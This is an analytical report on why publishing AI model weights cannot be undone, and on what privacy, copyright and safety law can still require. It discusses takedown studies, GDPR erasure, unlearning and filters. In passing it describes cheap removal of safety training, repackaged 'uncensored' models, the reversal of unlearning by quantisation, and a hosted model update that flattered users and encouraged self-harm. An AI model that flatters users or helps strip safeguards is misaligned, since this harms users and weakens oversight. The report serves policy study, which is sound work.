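# The irreversibility of releasing model weights across privacy, copyright and safety law

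## What does publishing model weights give away, and what would a recall require?

An AI model's weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine what the model does. Anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model. Many developers offer hosted models, which means they keep the weights on their own servers and let people use the model only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API). Others release open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama, DeepSeek's R1, Alibaba's Qwen and OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose weights anyone can download. People often call these models "open source", but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of them come without the training code and data that the term usually implies.

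Once a developer publishes a model's weights, people it cannot identify hold copies it cannot reach. Yet several laws are written as if someone could undo a publication. Privacy law may require a company to erase personal data, copyright law may require it to remove or destroy copies of a work, and safety law may require it to withdraw a dangerous product. How far a company can meet these requirements for a published model depends partly on the law and partly on what a downloader receives.

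### What a downloader receives

A language model turns an input, such as a question, into an output through a long sequence of arithmetic using fixed numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers by running the model on an enormous number of examples and adjusting the weights a little each time, so that the output comes closer to the target. The weights then encode what the model has learned, as NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, explained in its 2024 report on open models.

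Model weights are stored as one or more large files. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the larger model has about 117 billion weights, which take up 60.8 gibibytes, and it runs on a single data-centre chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. The smaller one takes up 12.8 gibibytes and runs on systems with as little as 16 gigabytes of memory, which many laptops have. Training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly 240 years for a single chip. A downloader gets the result of that training for the price of the bandwidth and needs nothing further from OpenAI to run it.

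Downloaders can also change the model, most commonly by fine-tuning it, which means continuing its training on a much smaller set of new examples, perhaps in a language the developer neglected. They can also store the weights at lower precision so that the model runs on cheaper hardware (quantisation), remove some weights (pruning) or combine several models into one (merging). All of this takes far less skill and computing power than training a model from scratch. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing.

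Deleting a released model does not affect its derivatives, the models that people have made from it. Public repositories hold millions of models, and Toh and Jain note that a substantial share of them derive from a comparatively small number of original releases. Users can download a derivative, alter it and upload it again, and after a few rounds it may be hard to tell where a model came from.

Downloaders may also receive some of the training data. The weights contain no readable archive of the texts or images used in training, but a model can sometimes reproduce a particular passage or picture closely enough for a person to recognise it. This retention is called memorisation. A developer cannot delete a memorised passage like a row in a database, because it has no known location in the file and is spread across weights that also serve other purposes. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight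 AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) observe more generally that knowledge is hard to remove or substantially modify once a model has absorbed it. Every copy of the weights includes the memorised material, and derivatives may retain it too.

### Which controls end at the download

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) describes access to AI models as a spectrum, from systems that never leave the company to releases of weights, data and code together. The important boundary is the point at which the public can download the weights, because a developer keeps some operational control over the model only if it stops short of that point.

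That control can be fine-grained. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes what a developer can do if a hosted model proves dangerous after launch. The developer can ban particular users, cap how often people use the model, filter outputs, disable features, prohibit certain applications, or shut the model down. It can also combine these measures, for example by giving emergency services full access while capping everyone else's use. O'Brien and colleagues consider the same restrictions "largely unenforceable" for open models.

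| Control | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can record requests and look for signs of abuse | Lost: requests never reach the developer |
| Account bans and usage caps | The developer can block or slow down a user | Lost: the user needs no account |
| Filters on inputs and outputs | Filters run on the developer's servers | The developer can supply filters, but the user can switch them off |
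| Updates and fixes | One change reaches every user | The developer can publish a new version, but users may keep the old one |
| Limits on permitted uses | The developer can enforce its terms by closing accounts | Licence terms may still apply, but the developer has no technical means of enforcing them |
| Shutdown | Access ends for everyone | Lost: the copy keeps working |

A developer that releases a model's weights loses every control in the table over the copies other people hold. It can still sell access to the model through its own service, where it keeps all of those controls.

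In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside evaluators then found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to an earlier version. It cannot do the same for downloaded copies of gpt-oss-120b, a model with public weights that users were downloading more than three million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. When OpenAI released that model, it warned that determined attackers could retrain it for harm and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

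Hosting a model does not give its developer complete control. Users find prompts that get around the safeguards of hosted models, and researchers have removed a closed model's safety training through the developer's own fine-tuning service, though the provider has a chance to notice this and can close the account. Hosting also protects only as long as the weights stay secret, since a thief who copied them would have everything that a downloader has. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but doubted that current security would stop the most capable attackers.

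A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but once it has published them it cannot go back to being their only holder. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) treats this irreversibility as a defining difference between open and closed release. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) makes it central to its guidance for developers. One of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open-weight models itself.

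### What open weights are good for

Publishing weights also has considerable benefits for developers and users. Outside researchers can check a developer's claims against the model itself, and some research into how models work internally is impossible without the weights. Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, so publication gives universities, small firms and poorer countries models they could not have built. They can adapt these models to a minority language, for example, or to medical note-taking. A hospital or bank can run the model on its own machines instead of sending confidential records to the developer, a benefit NTIA singles out. Tse and colleagues add that open weights spread the power to develop and govern AI beyond a few companies and countries.

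Some of the value of open weights comes from irreversibility itself, because nobody can cut off a user who already holds a working copy. Customers of hosted models can lose access, as happened in June 2026 when Anthropic disabled two of its models worldwide in response to a US export directive (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). For people living under hostile governments, secure access may matter more than convenience or cost. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, an advocate's essay in the Journal of Democracy from December 2026, presents open models as indispensable to activists who resist authoritarian rule.

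People who misuse a model have the same security. Casper and colleagues report that modified open-weight image generators have become the most common tools for producing synthetic child sexual abuse material. The potential for harm also grows as models become more capable. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the best open models were less than a year behind the best closed ones. They accept that the benefits of openness may outweigh the added risk when a model is not capable enough to be dangerous. The harder cases are models that are capable enough, including those found to be dangerous only after release.

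### Four ways of taking a model back

Talk of "taking back" a model can refer to four quite different acts, and a published model allows some of them but not others.

The simplest step is to end the supply. The developer of an open-weight model can still delete the files from its own pages and stop offering them. *Article 3* of the EU AI Act uses "withdrawal" for measures that aim to keep an AI system in the supply chain from reaching the market. Withdrawal affects future users but not people who have already downloaded the model.

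Sites that host model files for download, such as Hugging Face or Civitai, can also remove a model after a notice or an order, even if the developer objects. This makes the model harder to find, which Bengio and colleagues regard as a significant barrier to many casual misusers. However, it works only where there is a host to approach. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, where users' computers pass a file directly to one another with no central store. NTIA notes that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, whose operators can receive legal requests, whereas a 13-gigabyte file on a laptop involves no such intermediary.

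Disabling the copies that people already hold is much harder. This is what "recall" ordinarily means, and the EU AI Act similarly defines it as a measure that aims to get a system returned to its provider, taken out of service or disabled. Recalling a downloaded model would require three things that a developer normally lacks: a list of everyone who has a copy, a way to contact them, and either their cooperation or some means of stopping the model from running. A carmaker can often trace its customers through registration records, and each returned car is one fewer on the road, but someone who returns a file can keep an identical copy. An off switch would also be hard to build in, because the holder controls the hardware and software on which the model runs. Researchers have proposed publishing weights in a disguised form that works locally without revealing the originals, but *Towards Provable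 (In)Secure Model Weight Release Schemes* (2025) describes an attack that recovered the original weights from one such scheme.

The last possibility is to leave the copies in place and change what they contain. A developer might correct a flaw, or use unlearning, which alters a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. The developer can change its own copy and publish the result, but it cannot change copies that other people hold. Tse and colleagues observe that a fix for an open-weight model works only if the people building on that model adopt it. A hospital may well install a version that makes fewer errors, but someone who values the behaviour the developer wants to remove has good reason to keep the old model.

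Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is "no way to implement a wholesale rollback of all existing copies", mostly because a motivated person can still obtain a model after its removal if anyone has stored it locally or posted it elsewhere. Products that other companies have built on the model also inherit its flaws, and no central operator can repair them all at once. A partial recall is still possible. Withdrawal and takedown can reduce the number of people who obtain a model, and some holders will delete or update their copies when asked, but no one can guarantee that every copy is gone.

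### What the three bodies of law ask for

Under Article 17 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can ask an organisation to delete personal data about them, subject to conditions and exceptions. If a model has memorised such data, the request concerns a tiny part of what the weights contain, so removing the whole model would be a drastic remedy. The developer of a hosted model can at least filter the person's details out of the model's answers, though this may not count as erasure. For a published model, the fourth way of taking it back fits the request best, but it leaves existing copies unchanged.

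Copyright owners may object to the copies a developer made to assemble its training data, to the passages or images the model produces, and possibly to the weights themselves, if the law treats a memorised work as present in them. An owner may ask a host to take down infringing copies or ask a court to order their destruction. Both requests require an identifiable party who holds the file, and an order against the developer does not by itself delete copies that other people have downloaded.

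Safety law focuses on what a model can do or help someone do. A regulator that finds a model dangerous may want it off the market and out of use, regardless of whose data it was trained on. Withdrawing the model keeps it from some new users, but the people who most want to misuse it may already have it. A single remaining copy could be enough for a capable user to carry out the gravest kinds of misuse.

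## How much does deleting the public copies achieve?

Deleting a model from public sites could have nearly the same effect as a recall if few people kept a copy or shared it again. Two studies from September 2026, one of image models and one of language models, counted what people have copied and shared. Both concentrate on models that many hosts have reason to remove.

### Image models that break hosts' rules

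In *Monet*, Wang, Xu and Lin (2026) searched eight sites for text-to-image models whose makers openly advertise a use that hosts forbid. They pooled every prohibition and restriction in the rules of seven of the sites (the eighth, CivArchive, publishes none), then searched all eight for 99 terms based on those rules and collected 42,906 candidates. They used OpenAI's GPT-5 to read each candidate's title, tags, description and sample images, confirm that the model made pictures from text, and label the uses its maker advertised. This left 23,947 entries, dated from October 2022 to May 2026. Two human experts also labelled a random sample of 500 models, and about 88% of GPT-5's labels for that sample matched theirs.

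Wang and colleagues treat their total as a lower bound because a search of this kind would miss entries whose makers avoid the obvious words. But they also counted every version of a model separately, and every copy on another site, which raises the total. They pooled the seven sites' rules too, so a category counts even if only some of the sites restrict it. The largest category, sexualised poses and camera angles, covers 17,499 entries, but only three sites restrict it. At the other extreme, 1,105 entries advertise sexual content involving minors. About 95% of entries are add-on files that adjust a general image model, so they take little storage and are quick to copy.

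The study's best-known figure is that 9,760 of the entries (40.76%) are mirrors, copies that one site took from another to enlarge its own collection. Wang and colleagues identified them from the sites' own labels.

| Site | Entries found | Entries labelled as mirrors |
|---|---|---|
| Civitai | 10,678 | 0 |
| CivArchive | 8,318 | 8,318 |
| LiblibAI | 1,708 | 387 |
| Shakker | 1,015 | 0 |
| SeaArt | 806 | 750 |
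| TensorArt | 781 | 305 |
| Hugging Face | 621 | 0 |
| ModelScope | 20 | 0 |

CivArchive supplies 85% of the mirrors because it catalogues models from elsewhere, so every entry on it counts as a mirror. Without CivArchive, the share of entries that are mirrors falls to about 9% (1,442 of 15,629). The true share is probably higher, since a user who copies a model to another site doesn't have to label it as a copy.

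CivArchive mostly links to files that other sites store, so an entry there is not always an extra copy. About 69% of its entries offer a direct download link, and nearly all of those include a link to Civitai, which would stop working if Civitai deleted the file. Only 2,099 entries link to a copy on Hugging Face, where CivArchive asks its contributors to put backups. So the 40.76% figure shows that catalogues of these models overlap heavily, but it overstates how many spare copies exist.

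### What survived Civitai's bans

Civitai is the main source of the mirrored models, and changes to its rules provide a natural experiment. On 23 April 2025 it banned content depicting incest, self-harm and certain fetishes, and made content imitating real people harder to find. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers* traces the change to pressure from payment companies. Of the study's entries from April 2025, 62% are on CivArchive, and 79% of those came from Civitai on 24 April, the day after the ban.

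Wang and colleagues call this a migration and suggest that the new rules influenced where developers chose to publish. The timing certainly points to the rules, but "backup" may be a better word than "migration". A bulk import by the archive or its volunteers would look the same as thousands of developers moving, and developers do not seem to have left Civitai, which gained 451 of these models in April and 446 in May.

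By the end of the study, CivArchive still offered 997 models that Civitai had removed. The paper's abstract gives this as 11.99% of the models, using CivArchive's 8,318 entries as the denominator. As a share of all 23,947 models in the collection, the figure is 4.2%. Neither percentage is a survival rate, which would require dividing by the number of models that Civitai had banned.

A later ban allows a rough estimate of how much deletion achieves. In May 2025 Civitai prohibited all models designed to imitate real people, which users were combining with pornographic models to make sexual images of celebrities and private individuals. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) had found more than 34,000 such models available for download, the great majority on Civitai, with millions of downloads in total. Civitai gave uploaders brief notice, and users organised on Discord to save what they could. Laura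 Wagner and Eva Cetinic of the University of Zurich later compiled a list of at least 50,000 models that Civitai had deleted. Using that list, a reporter found more than 5,000 of the models on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

That is about one in ten, which is a minimum because the rescue effort was still going on and the reporter looked at only one host. Even so, a few weeks of organised copying had visibly saved only a small part of what Civitai deleted. The saved copies were also hard to find. Uploaders had given them names such as "Test model", so searching Hugging Face for a celebrity's name turned up nothing. Users had to look up the model's old name, old address or hash (a code computed from the file that identifies it) on a separate archive site.

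### Repackaged language models

10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) covers language models from which someone has deliberately removed the safety training. 10a Labs, a firm that studies the misuse of AI, searched Hugging Face for such models published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 originals and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed by other people to run on ordinary computers. The average was 2.4 copies per original, but one producer's 192 originals account for roughly 1,800 copies, or more than nine each.

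Making these models and copying them are largely separate activities. Only 24% of producers also redistribute, and 61% published just one model. Copying is more concentrated, with three accounts making 52% of all the repackaged copies. The largest of these accounts takes requests from the public.

10a Labs concludes that removing models at the source "does not meaningfully reduce availability". Its data make this plausible, but the firm counted copies and did not track what happens after a removal. After it had gathered its data, one of the three large accounts disappeared from Hugging Face along with its 936 copies, which provided a small, unplanned test. 10a Labs states that further copies of these survive elsewhere, but gives no count. Two other weaknesses are that the study counts pages on Hugging Face rather than distinct sets of weights, and that no human checked the language model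 that sorted the pages.

### The removal of Stable Diffusion 1.5

Both studies deal mostly with derivatives, but in the case of Stable Diffusion 1.5, the original of a very popular model disappeared. The company Runway created this image generator with funding from Stability AI. In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, the dataset used to train the model, contained links to images of child sexual abuse. The report's author, David Thiel, who did not ask for a recall, wanted legitimate platforms to stop offering the model so that it would "disappear from all but the darkest corners of the internet", as PBS's *Study shows AI image-generators are being trained on explicit photos of children* put it.

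Eight months later Runway deleted the model from its Hugging Face page. The company called this a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Two AI safety experts who had been asking the hosts about the model suspected that their questions had contributed to the deletion. Their IEEE Spectrum article, *Was an AI Image Generator Taken Down for Making Child Porn?* (2024), reported that users had downloaded the model from Hugging Face more than 6 million times in the preceding month. Civitai continued to offer it, along with hundreds of derivatives, and told the experts it would remove the model only if there was evidence of misuse.

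Other users then put the same model back on Hugging Face. On one copy's page, *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*, the uploader labels it a mirror of Runway's deprecated original. Hugging Face's *Image Generation*, a list of models from about March 2026, shows 1.51 million beside the most popular copy, in the position where the site normally puts downloads over the past month. If that figure is comparable to the earlier one, monthly downloads fell by about three-quarters in a year and a half.

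The removal can't be credited with the whole fall, because newer image generators had come out in the meantime. The same list shows 1.78 million downloads for Stable Diffusion XL, a successor. Download counts also don't show how many people used a model, since automated systems may fetch the same file many times. Still, it seems clear that anyone who wanted the model in 2026 could get it from the site that had stopped offering it in 2024. Its derivatives persist too. Wang and colleagues found 4,812 entries based on the first two generations of Stable Diffusion, more than for any other model family except one.

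### Why the last copy is so hard to remove

Deletion can remove most copies of a model and still fall short of a recall. Suppose a model has *k* copies, and an attempt to remove any one of them succeeds with probability *q*, independently of the others. The chance that all of them disappear is *q*^*k*.

| Number of copies | Chance that all disappear if *q* = 0.9 | Chance that all disappear if *q* = 0.99 |
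|---|---|---|
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 10 | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 61% |
| 1,000 | practically zero | 0.004% |

Three copies, counting the original, is close to the average in the 10a Labs data. Ten is about right for the producer whose models people copied most. Nobody has measured *q*, and 0.9 is probably optimistic for a host that acts on complaints.

With 50 copies and *q* at 0.9, an average of 45 disappear and five remain. A casual visitor to a model site may never come across those five, but someone determined to find the model needs only one. The campaign has then succeeded in reducing access but failed as a recall. Which of the two matters depends on the harm. Fewer users should mean fewer victims if the concern is sexual images of classmates, but if it is help with a biological weapon, the five remaining copies may matter more than the 45 deleted ones.

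Copies do not disappear independently of one another, although the formula assumes they do. The Hugging Face files that CivArchive links to came from just 424 accounts, and a third of the repositories that hold them contain more than 100 model files each. When a host closes an account, all the files in it disappear at once. If 50 copies sit in five accounts, and the host removes each account with probability 0.9, the chance of clearing them all is 59%, compared with 0.5% if each copy were removed independently with the same probability.

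Other connections between copies make complete removal less likely. A host that sees nothing wrong with a model will leave up every copy it holds. A ban can also prompt people to make more copies, as Civitai's did, so *k* grows just as removals begin. And *q* is close to zero for a copy on a private hard drive, which brings the whole product close to zero however reliably the hosts delete theirs.

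### What deletion can still accomplish

Most people who use these models depend on a few intermediaries. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) estimates that tens of distribution platforms stand between the thousands of people who modify open video models and the millions who use the results. It traces a disproportionate share of the sexual AI videos online to a few models, whose variants circulate largely through a few platforms. A policy change at one platform can therefore affect many users. When Civitai banned models of real people, 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow* predicted that the ban would significantly hamper the making of nonconsensual pornography, "at least temporarily". Payment companies did much to bring about Civitai's new rules, so pressure on a host can come from outside the courts and without a takedown notice.

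Some intermediaries also run the models for their customers. Wang and colleagues found 3,930 entries from their collection offered through two commercial services, whose users never download a file. Those services can switch a model off for all their customers, just as a developer can with a model it hosts itself.

Hosts do not always use their power to delete models. Hugging Face recently removed a model marketed for cyberattacks, but *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reported in November that many similar ones remained. In July, the site held more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Wang and colleagues propose that hosts share the hashes of files they have banned. This could at least keep hosts from repeating one another's work, although even a slight change to a file changes its hash.

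Speed also matters, because people can download more copies each day a model stays online. In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher trained a language model on posts from a notoriously racist message board and uploaded it to Hugging Face, where anyone could download it with one click. Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, recount that the site's chief executive intervened after three days, first asking for more warnings and fewer ways to run the model. The staff blocked access completely only after further discussion.

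Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of the models on its site have fewer than 200 downloads in total, so few people could hold a copy of any one of them. Deleting such a model early may well remove every copy that anyone would have used. The 200 most popular models account for 49.6% of all downloads. People are most likely to have saved copies of these models, which also have the most potential to do harm at scale.

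The cost of running very large models is a further barrier to using them. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills about a terabyte. A hard drive of that size is cheap, but holding the whole model in working memory would take thirteen data-centre chips with 80 gigabytes each. Someone who has kept such a file may have to rent the hardware from a company that can refuse. This barrier does little to limit the use of the models that people actually copy. In the 10a Labs data, 41% of entries have between 3 and 8 billion weights, which is small enough for laptops and home graphics cards.

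Surviving copies should also become less dangerous with age, since most users prefer better models. This happens more slowly than the pace of new releases would suggest. As of August 2026, no model from that year had reached the 25 most downloaded on Hugging Face, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026). Old models also don't lose their capabilities, so one that could produce convincing abuse images in 2022 still can.

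### The copies that nobody has counted

Both large studies searched public pages and did not measure private copies. 10a Labs acknowledges that it could not see private repositories, models on people's own servers or files that users pass on directly. Download counts are a poor substitute because some downloaders will have fetched the file repeatedly and others will have deleted it. The entries in the Wang study average about 8,800 downloads each, and the most popular has 19 million. Even if only a small fraction of those downloads correspond to people who still hold a working copy, there could be many thousands of them.

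The studies also do not follow a set of models from before a takedown to well after it, or compare the amount of abuse in the two periods. They can show that copies remain, but not how many people gave up looking for them, which is the number needed to measure how much good a takedown does.

Anyone with a private copy can make the model public again, as the leak of Meta's LLaMA model showed in 2023. Some people now collect copies in case the public ones are removed. After Anthropic shut down two models in June 2026, users of Nvidia's developer forum discussed how to prepare for similar restrictions on Hugging Face in a thread called *White house just restrict the access to Chatgpt 5.6*. One user was downloading models to a storage device at home, which automatically sent a second copy to another location.

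## Can people have their personal data erased from a released model?

If a published language model can output someone's home address, that person may be able to use the GDPR to make the developer correct its own copy of the model and stop distributing the old one. The developer may also have to make some effort to tell others who hold the model. But the developer has no control over their copies, and someone who runs the model privately at home may have no duty to act.

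### Do the weights contain personal data?

The GDPR covers personal data, meaning any information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain none, nobody can demand erasure from them. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that language models contain no personal data. These models split text into tokens, which are often fragments of words, and learn numerical relationships between them. A name such as "Mia Müller" becomes several fragments, and the authority argued that none of them identifies anyone. On this view, storing a model does not count as processing personal data, and people can make requests only about a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Developers must still train their models lawfully, but in the authority's view, unlawful training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

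If Hamburg is right, publishing weights does not weaken the right to erasure, because that right never applied to weights. Five months later, however, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, declined to give models a blanket exemption. According to its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), training data may remain "absorbed" in the weights in mathematical form, and information can relate to a person even if only a machine can read it.

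That seems a good reply to the argument about fragments. A compressed photograph contains no recognisable face either until software unpacks it. Hamburg was on firmer ground in pointing out that a model can produce a true statement about someone by chance, and that extracting data may take more effort than anyone is likely to make. The EDPB turned the question of effort into a test. A model counts as anonymous only if two things are very unlikely for any person whose data went into its training:

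- someone extracts that person's data directly from the weights;
- someone obtains the data by querying the model, whether deliberately or by accident.

To judge whether a model is anonymous, authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to identify people from it, given the cost, time and available technology. Some models are not anonymous because of what they are designed to do, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice. Authorities assess other models case by case, and a developer that cannot document its claim of anonymity may be in breach for that reason alone.

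Publishing the weights makes this test harder to pass. The EDPB contrasts a model that only employees can use with a public one, which an unknown number of people can attack by unknown methods. People who download the model can query it without limit and inspect its weights. The EDPB also notes that measures to control a model's outputs may do nothing to stop direct extraction. A release therefore makes the GDPR more likely to apply to the weights and removes most of the developer's ways to comply.

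Whether a model counts as anonymous can also change after release, so CNIL, the French data protection authority, advises developers to recheck their conclusions as extraction techniques improve. According to CNIL's *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), if someone extracts personal data from a model that its developer had thought anonymous, the developer may have to report a data breach within 72 hours, and CNIL can require it to retrain or remove the model. The developer is not necessarily at fault, since the attack may have been unforeseeable. It should still prevent further use of the weakness, but it cannot do that for copies on other people's computers.

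CNIL's *Ensuring and facilitating the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2026) treats large language models trained on public sources as generally containing personal data, especially about public figures. Researchers have extracted private details from such models. In one case, described in CNIL's *Un outil pour explorer la généalogie des modèles d’IA en source ouverte*, a version of ChatGPT gave out a person's name, address and telephone number.

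### Who is responsible for a downloaded copy?

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. The developer is normally the controller for training. A company that downloads the model and builds it into its own service makes its own decisions about processing, so it becomes a controller for that use. The EDPB expects authorities to assess both the developer and the company.

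A hospital that runs a downloaded model cannot refer every complaint to the developer, even though it probably lacks the data and money to retrain the model. CNIL's *Open source practices in artificial intelligence* acknowledges that users of open models are not in the best position to comply, and asks the developer to do what it can to support compliance along the whole chain.

Companies should also check how the developer obtained its data before they deploy a model. The EDPB suggests that they ask whether the data came from a breach and whether a court or authority has found an infringement. Once such a finding is public, a company can hardly claim that it didn't know. A ruling against one developer could persuade many law-abiding businesses to drop its model, although the EDPB does not say that every later use is unlawful.

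Erasure is harder to require of private users because the GDPR exempts purely personal or household activities. CNIL has suggested that this exemption might cover volunteers who contribute to open models, which could leave people without rights over the models those volunteers upload. But in *Lindqvist* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice refused to apply the exemption to personal data on a website that anyone could visit. By the same reasoning, the exemption would cover an enthusiast who runs a model at home but not one who uploads a derivative for the public. The GDPR may also not apply to a company that has no establishment in the EU and neither offers goods or services to people there nor monitors their behaviour.

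### When does a developer have to erase data?

Article 17 gives people a right to erasure on several grounds. The most relevant are that the developer processed their data unlawfully, that they withdrew consent, and that they successfully objected to the processing. Under Article 21, people can object for reasons connected with their own situation if a developer uses their data on the basis of its "legitimate interests". The developer must then stop unless it has compelling grounds to continue. Article 17 also has exceptions, including for freedom of expression and some scientific research.

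The developer first has to establish whether the model has retained anything about the person. CNIL does not expect the developer to find every trace, because it considers this generally impossible with current methods. It recommends a procedure for querying the model, and the person can help by supplying prompts that appear to reveal their data. A correct answer may not mean that the model has retained the data, because a chatbot can look up facts on the web or in a connected database. If the answer came from the database, deleting the entry there would be enough, without any change to the weights.

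CNIL weighs the harm to the person against the burden on the developer. In one of its examples, a public figure asks for erasure from a language model that accurately describes their public role. The developer can in principle refuse, because retraining would be very expensive. In another, an insurance model reveals how much a customer received for a claim, and the developer must in principle find a solution. CNIL adds that as techniques improve, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today.

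This balancing is clearly justified when the request follows from an objection, because Article 21 requires a comparison of interests. The case for it is weaker when the developer had no lawful basis for using the data, because Article 17 lists unlawful processing as a separate ground for erasure and makes no general exception for cost. A developer that took data unlawfully and then published the resulting model might struggle to argue that the expense of correcting it should count in its favour.

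### Retraining, unlearning and filters

A developer that accepts a request has three technical options.

| Method | Hosted model | Downloaded copies |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining without the data | Removes the data's influence once the new version replaces the old | Old copies remain unchanged; holders can choose to replace them |
| Approximate unlearning | May suppress or weaken what the model retained, with no guarantee of removal | Old copies remain unchanged; holders of the new version may be able to recover the data |
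| Output filters | Can block disclosure while the data stays in the weights | Holders can remove the filter or run the weights without it |

Retraining means deleting the person's data from the training set and training the model again. It is the most dependable method because the new model never processes the deleted examples. But it works only if the developer finds every copy of the data, and a famous person's birthday may appear on thousands of pages.

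According to CNIL's *AI system development* (2026), a developer that still has the training data must "by default" retrain the model when people exercise their rights over it. The developer may handle requests in batches and has up to three months to respond in complex cases. If it can show that retraining would be disproportionate, it can use other measures, such as filters.

Retraining can be expensive. Repeating the 2.1 million chip-hours of training behind gpt-oss-120b would cost about $4.2 million, at an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour. A developer that did this every three months would spend nearly $17 million a year, before paying staff or testing the results. Each version it replaced would also remain in circulation.

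*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes reducing the computation needed for retraining by splitting the training data into parts, training a model on each and combining the models' answers. If a person's data is in only one of 20 equal parts, the developer needs to retrain only that part's model, which takes roughly a twentieth of the computation. But the developer must plan for this from the start, and models that each learn from less data may perform worse. Large language models are normally single models trained on all the data.

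Approximate unlearning avoids a full repeat by adjusting the finished model. A simple form reverses the aim of ordinary training for the passages to be forgotten, increasing the model's prediction error there while keeping it low elsewhere. In symbols, the developer tries to minimise

*E*(keep) − *λE*(forget),

where *E* is the prediction error on each set of text and *λ* determines how strongly the developer pushes the model to forget. If *λ* is too low, the data may remain. If it is too high, the model may lose the ability to do other things.

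A model can stop repeating a fact that its weights still contain. Deeb and Roger tested this in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024). They applied unlearning methods to a set of facts, then retrained the models on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. This recovered 88% of the accuracy the models had before unlearning, so the information had evidently remained in the weights in some form.

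Even routine compression can reverse unlearning. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues studied unlearning methods that try to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained on average 21% of the knowledge they were meant to forget, and quantising them to a much lower precision raised this to 83%. Someone who compresses a model to run it at home could therefore restore a person's data without intending to.

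These results concern particular methods and test sets and do not prove that reliable unlearning is impossible. CNIL describes the research as promising, but in January 2026 it named only retraining and filters as the main techniques available and found current solutions unsatisfactory in some cases. Its first recommendation is to anonymise the training data or, failing that, to make sure the finished model is anonymous.

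Filters, which block or replace personal details in a chatbot's answers, are much cheaper. CNIL prefers general filtering rules to a blacklist of people who have complained, because an attacker might work out who is on the list from the blocked answers. It accepts filters only if the developer can show that they work and that users cannot bypass them.

A developer that has published its model's weights can rarely meet that condition, and CNIL notes that it may then need to retrain the model and update the published version. A developer that hosts its model can use a filter instead when retraining costs too much. Once the weights are published, a filter applies only when people use the developer's own service or choose to keep the filter.

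### Telling the people who hold copies

The GDPR covers cases where data has spread before a person asks for erasure. Under Article 17(2), a controller that has made the data public and must erase it has to take "reasonable steps", given the available technology and the cost, to tell other controllers about the request. Article 19 also requires a controller to tell each recipient of the data about the erasure, unless this is impossible or would involve "disproportionate effort". The EDPB thinks Article 19 may be relevant when one company has developed a model and another has deployed it.

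These duties require passing on information, which does not erase anyone else's copy but can still have practical consequences. In *Proximus* (2022), a case about a Belgian telephone directory, the Court of Justice held that an authority could require the publisher to inform search engines of a subscriber's request for erasure. Search engines are easy to identify and have their own legal duties. The same is largely true of companies that offer a popular model to their customers, but not of anonymous downloaders.

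For a model, reasonable steps might include posting a notice on the download page, messaging registered users and asking hosts to alert the makers of derivatives. CNIL recommends that developers keep a record of downloads or distribute data through an API where possible. It also suggests collecting contact details before giving access to a model, as Meta has done for Llama on Hugging Face, although it acknowledges that this goes against the spirit of open source. A contact list will not include people who received the file from someone else.

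A developer that keeps no record of who has its model may more easily argue that notification is impossible. CNIL's *Respect and facilitate the exercise of data subjects’ rights* (2024), an earlier draft of its guidance, gave open-source publication as an example of when an organisation might be unable to identify recipients precisely. If authorities accepted that argument without question, they would reward developers for not knowing who had their models. They could instead treat the lack of any record as a failure of "data protection by design", which Article 25 requires from the outset.

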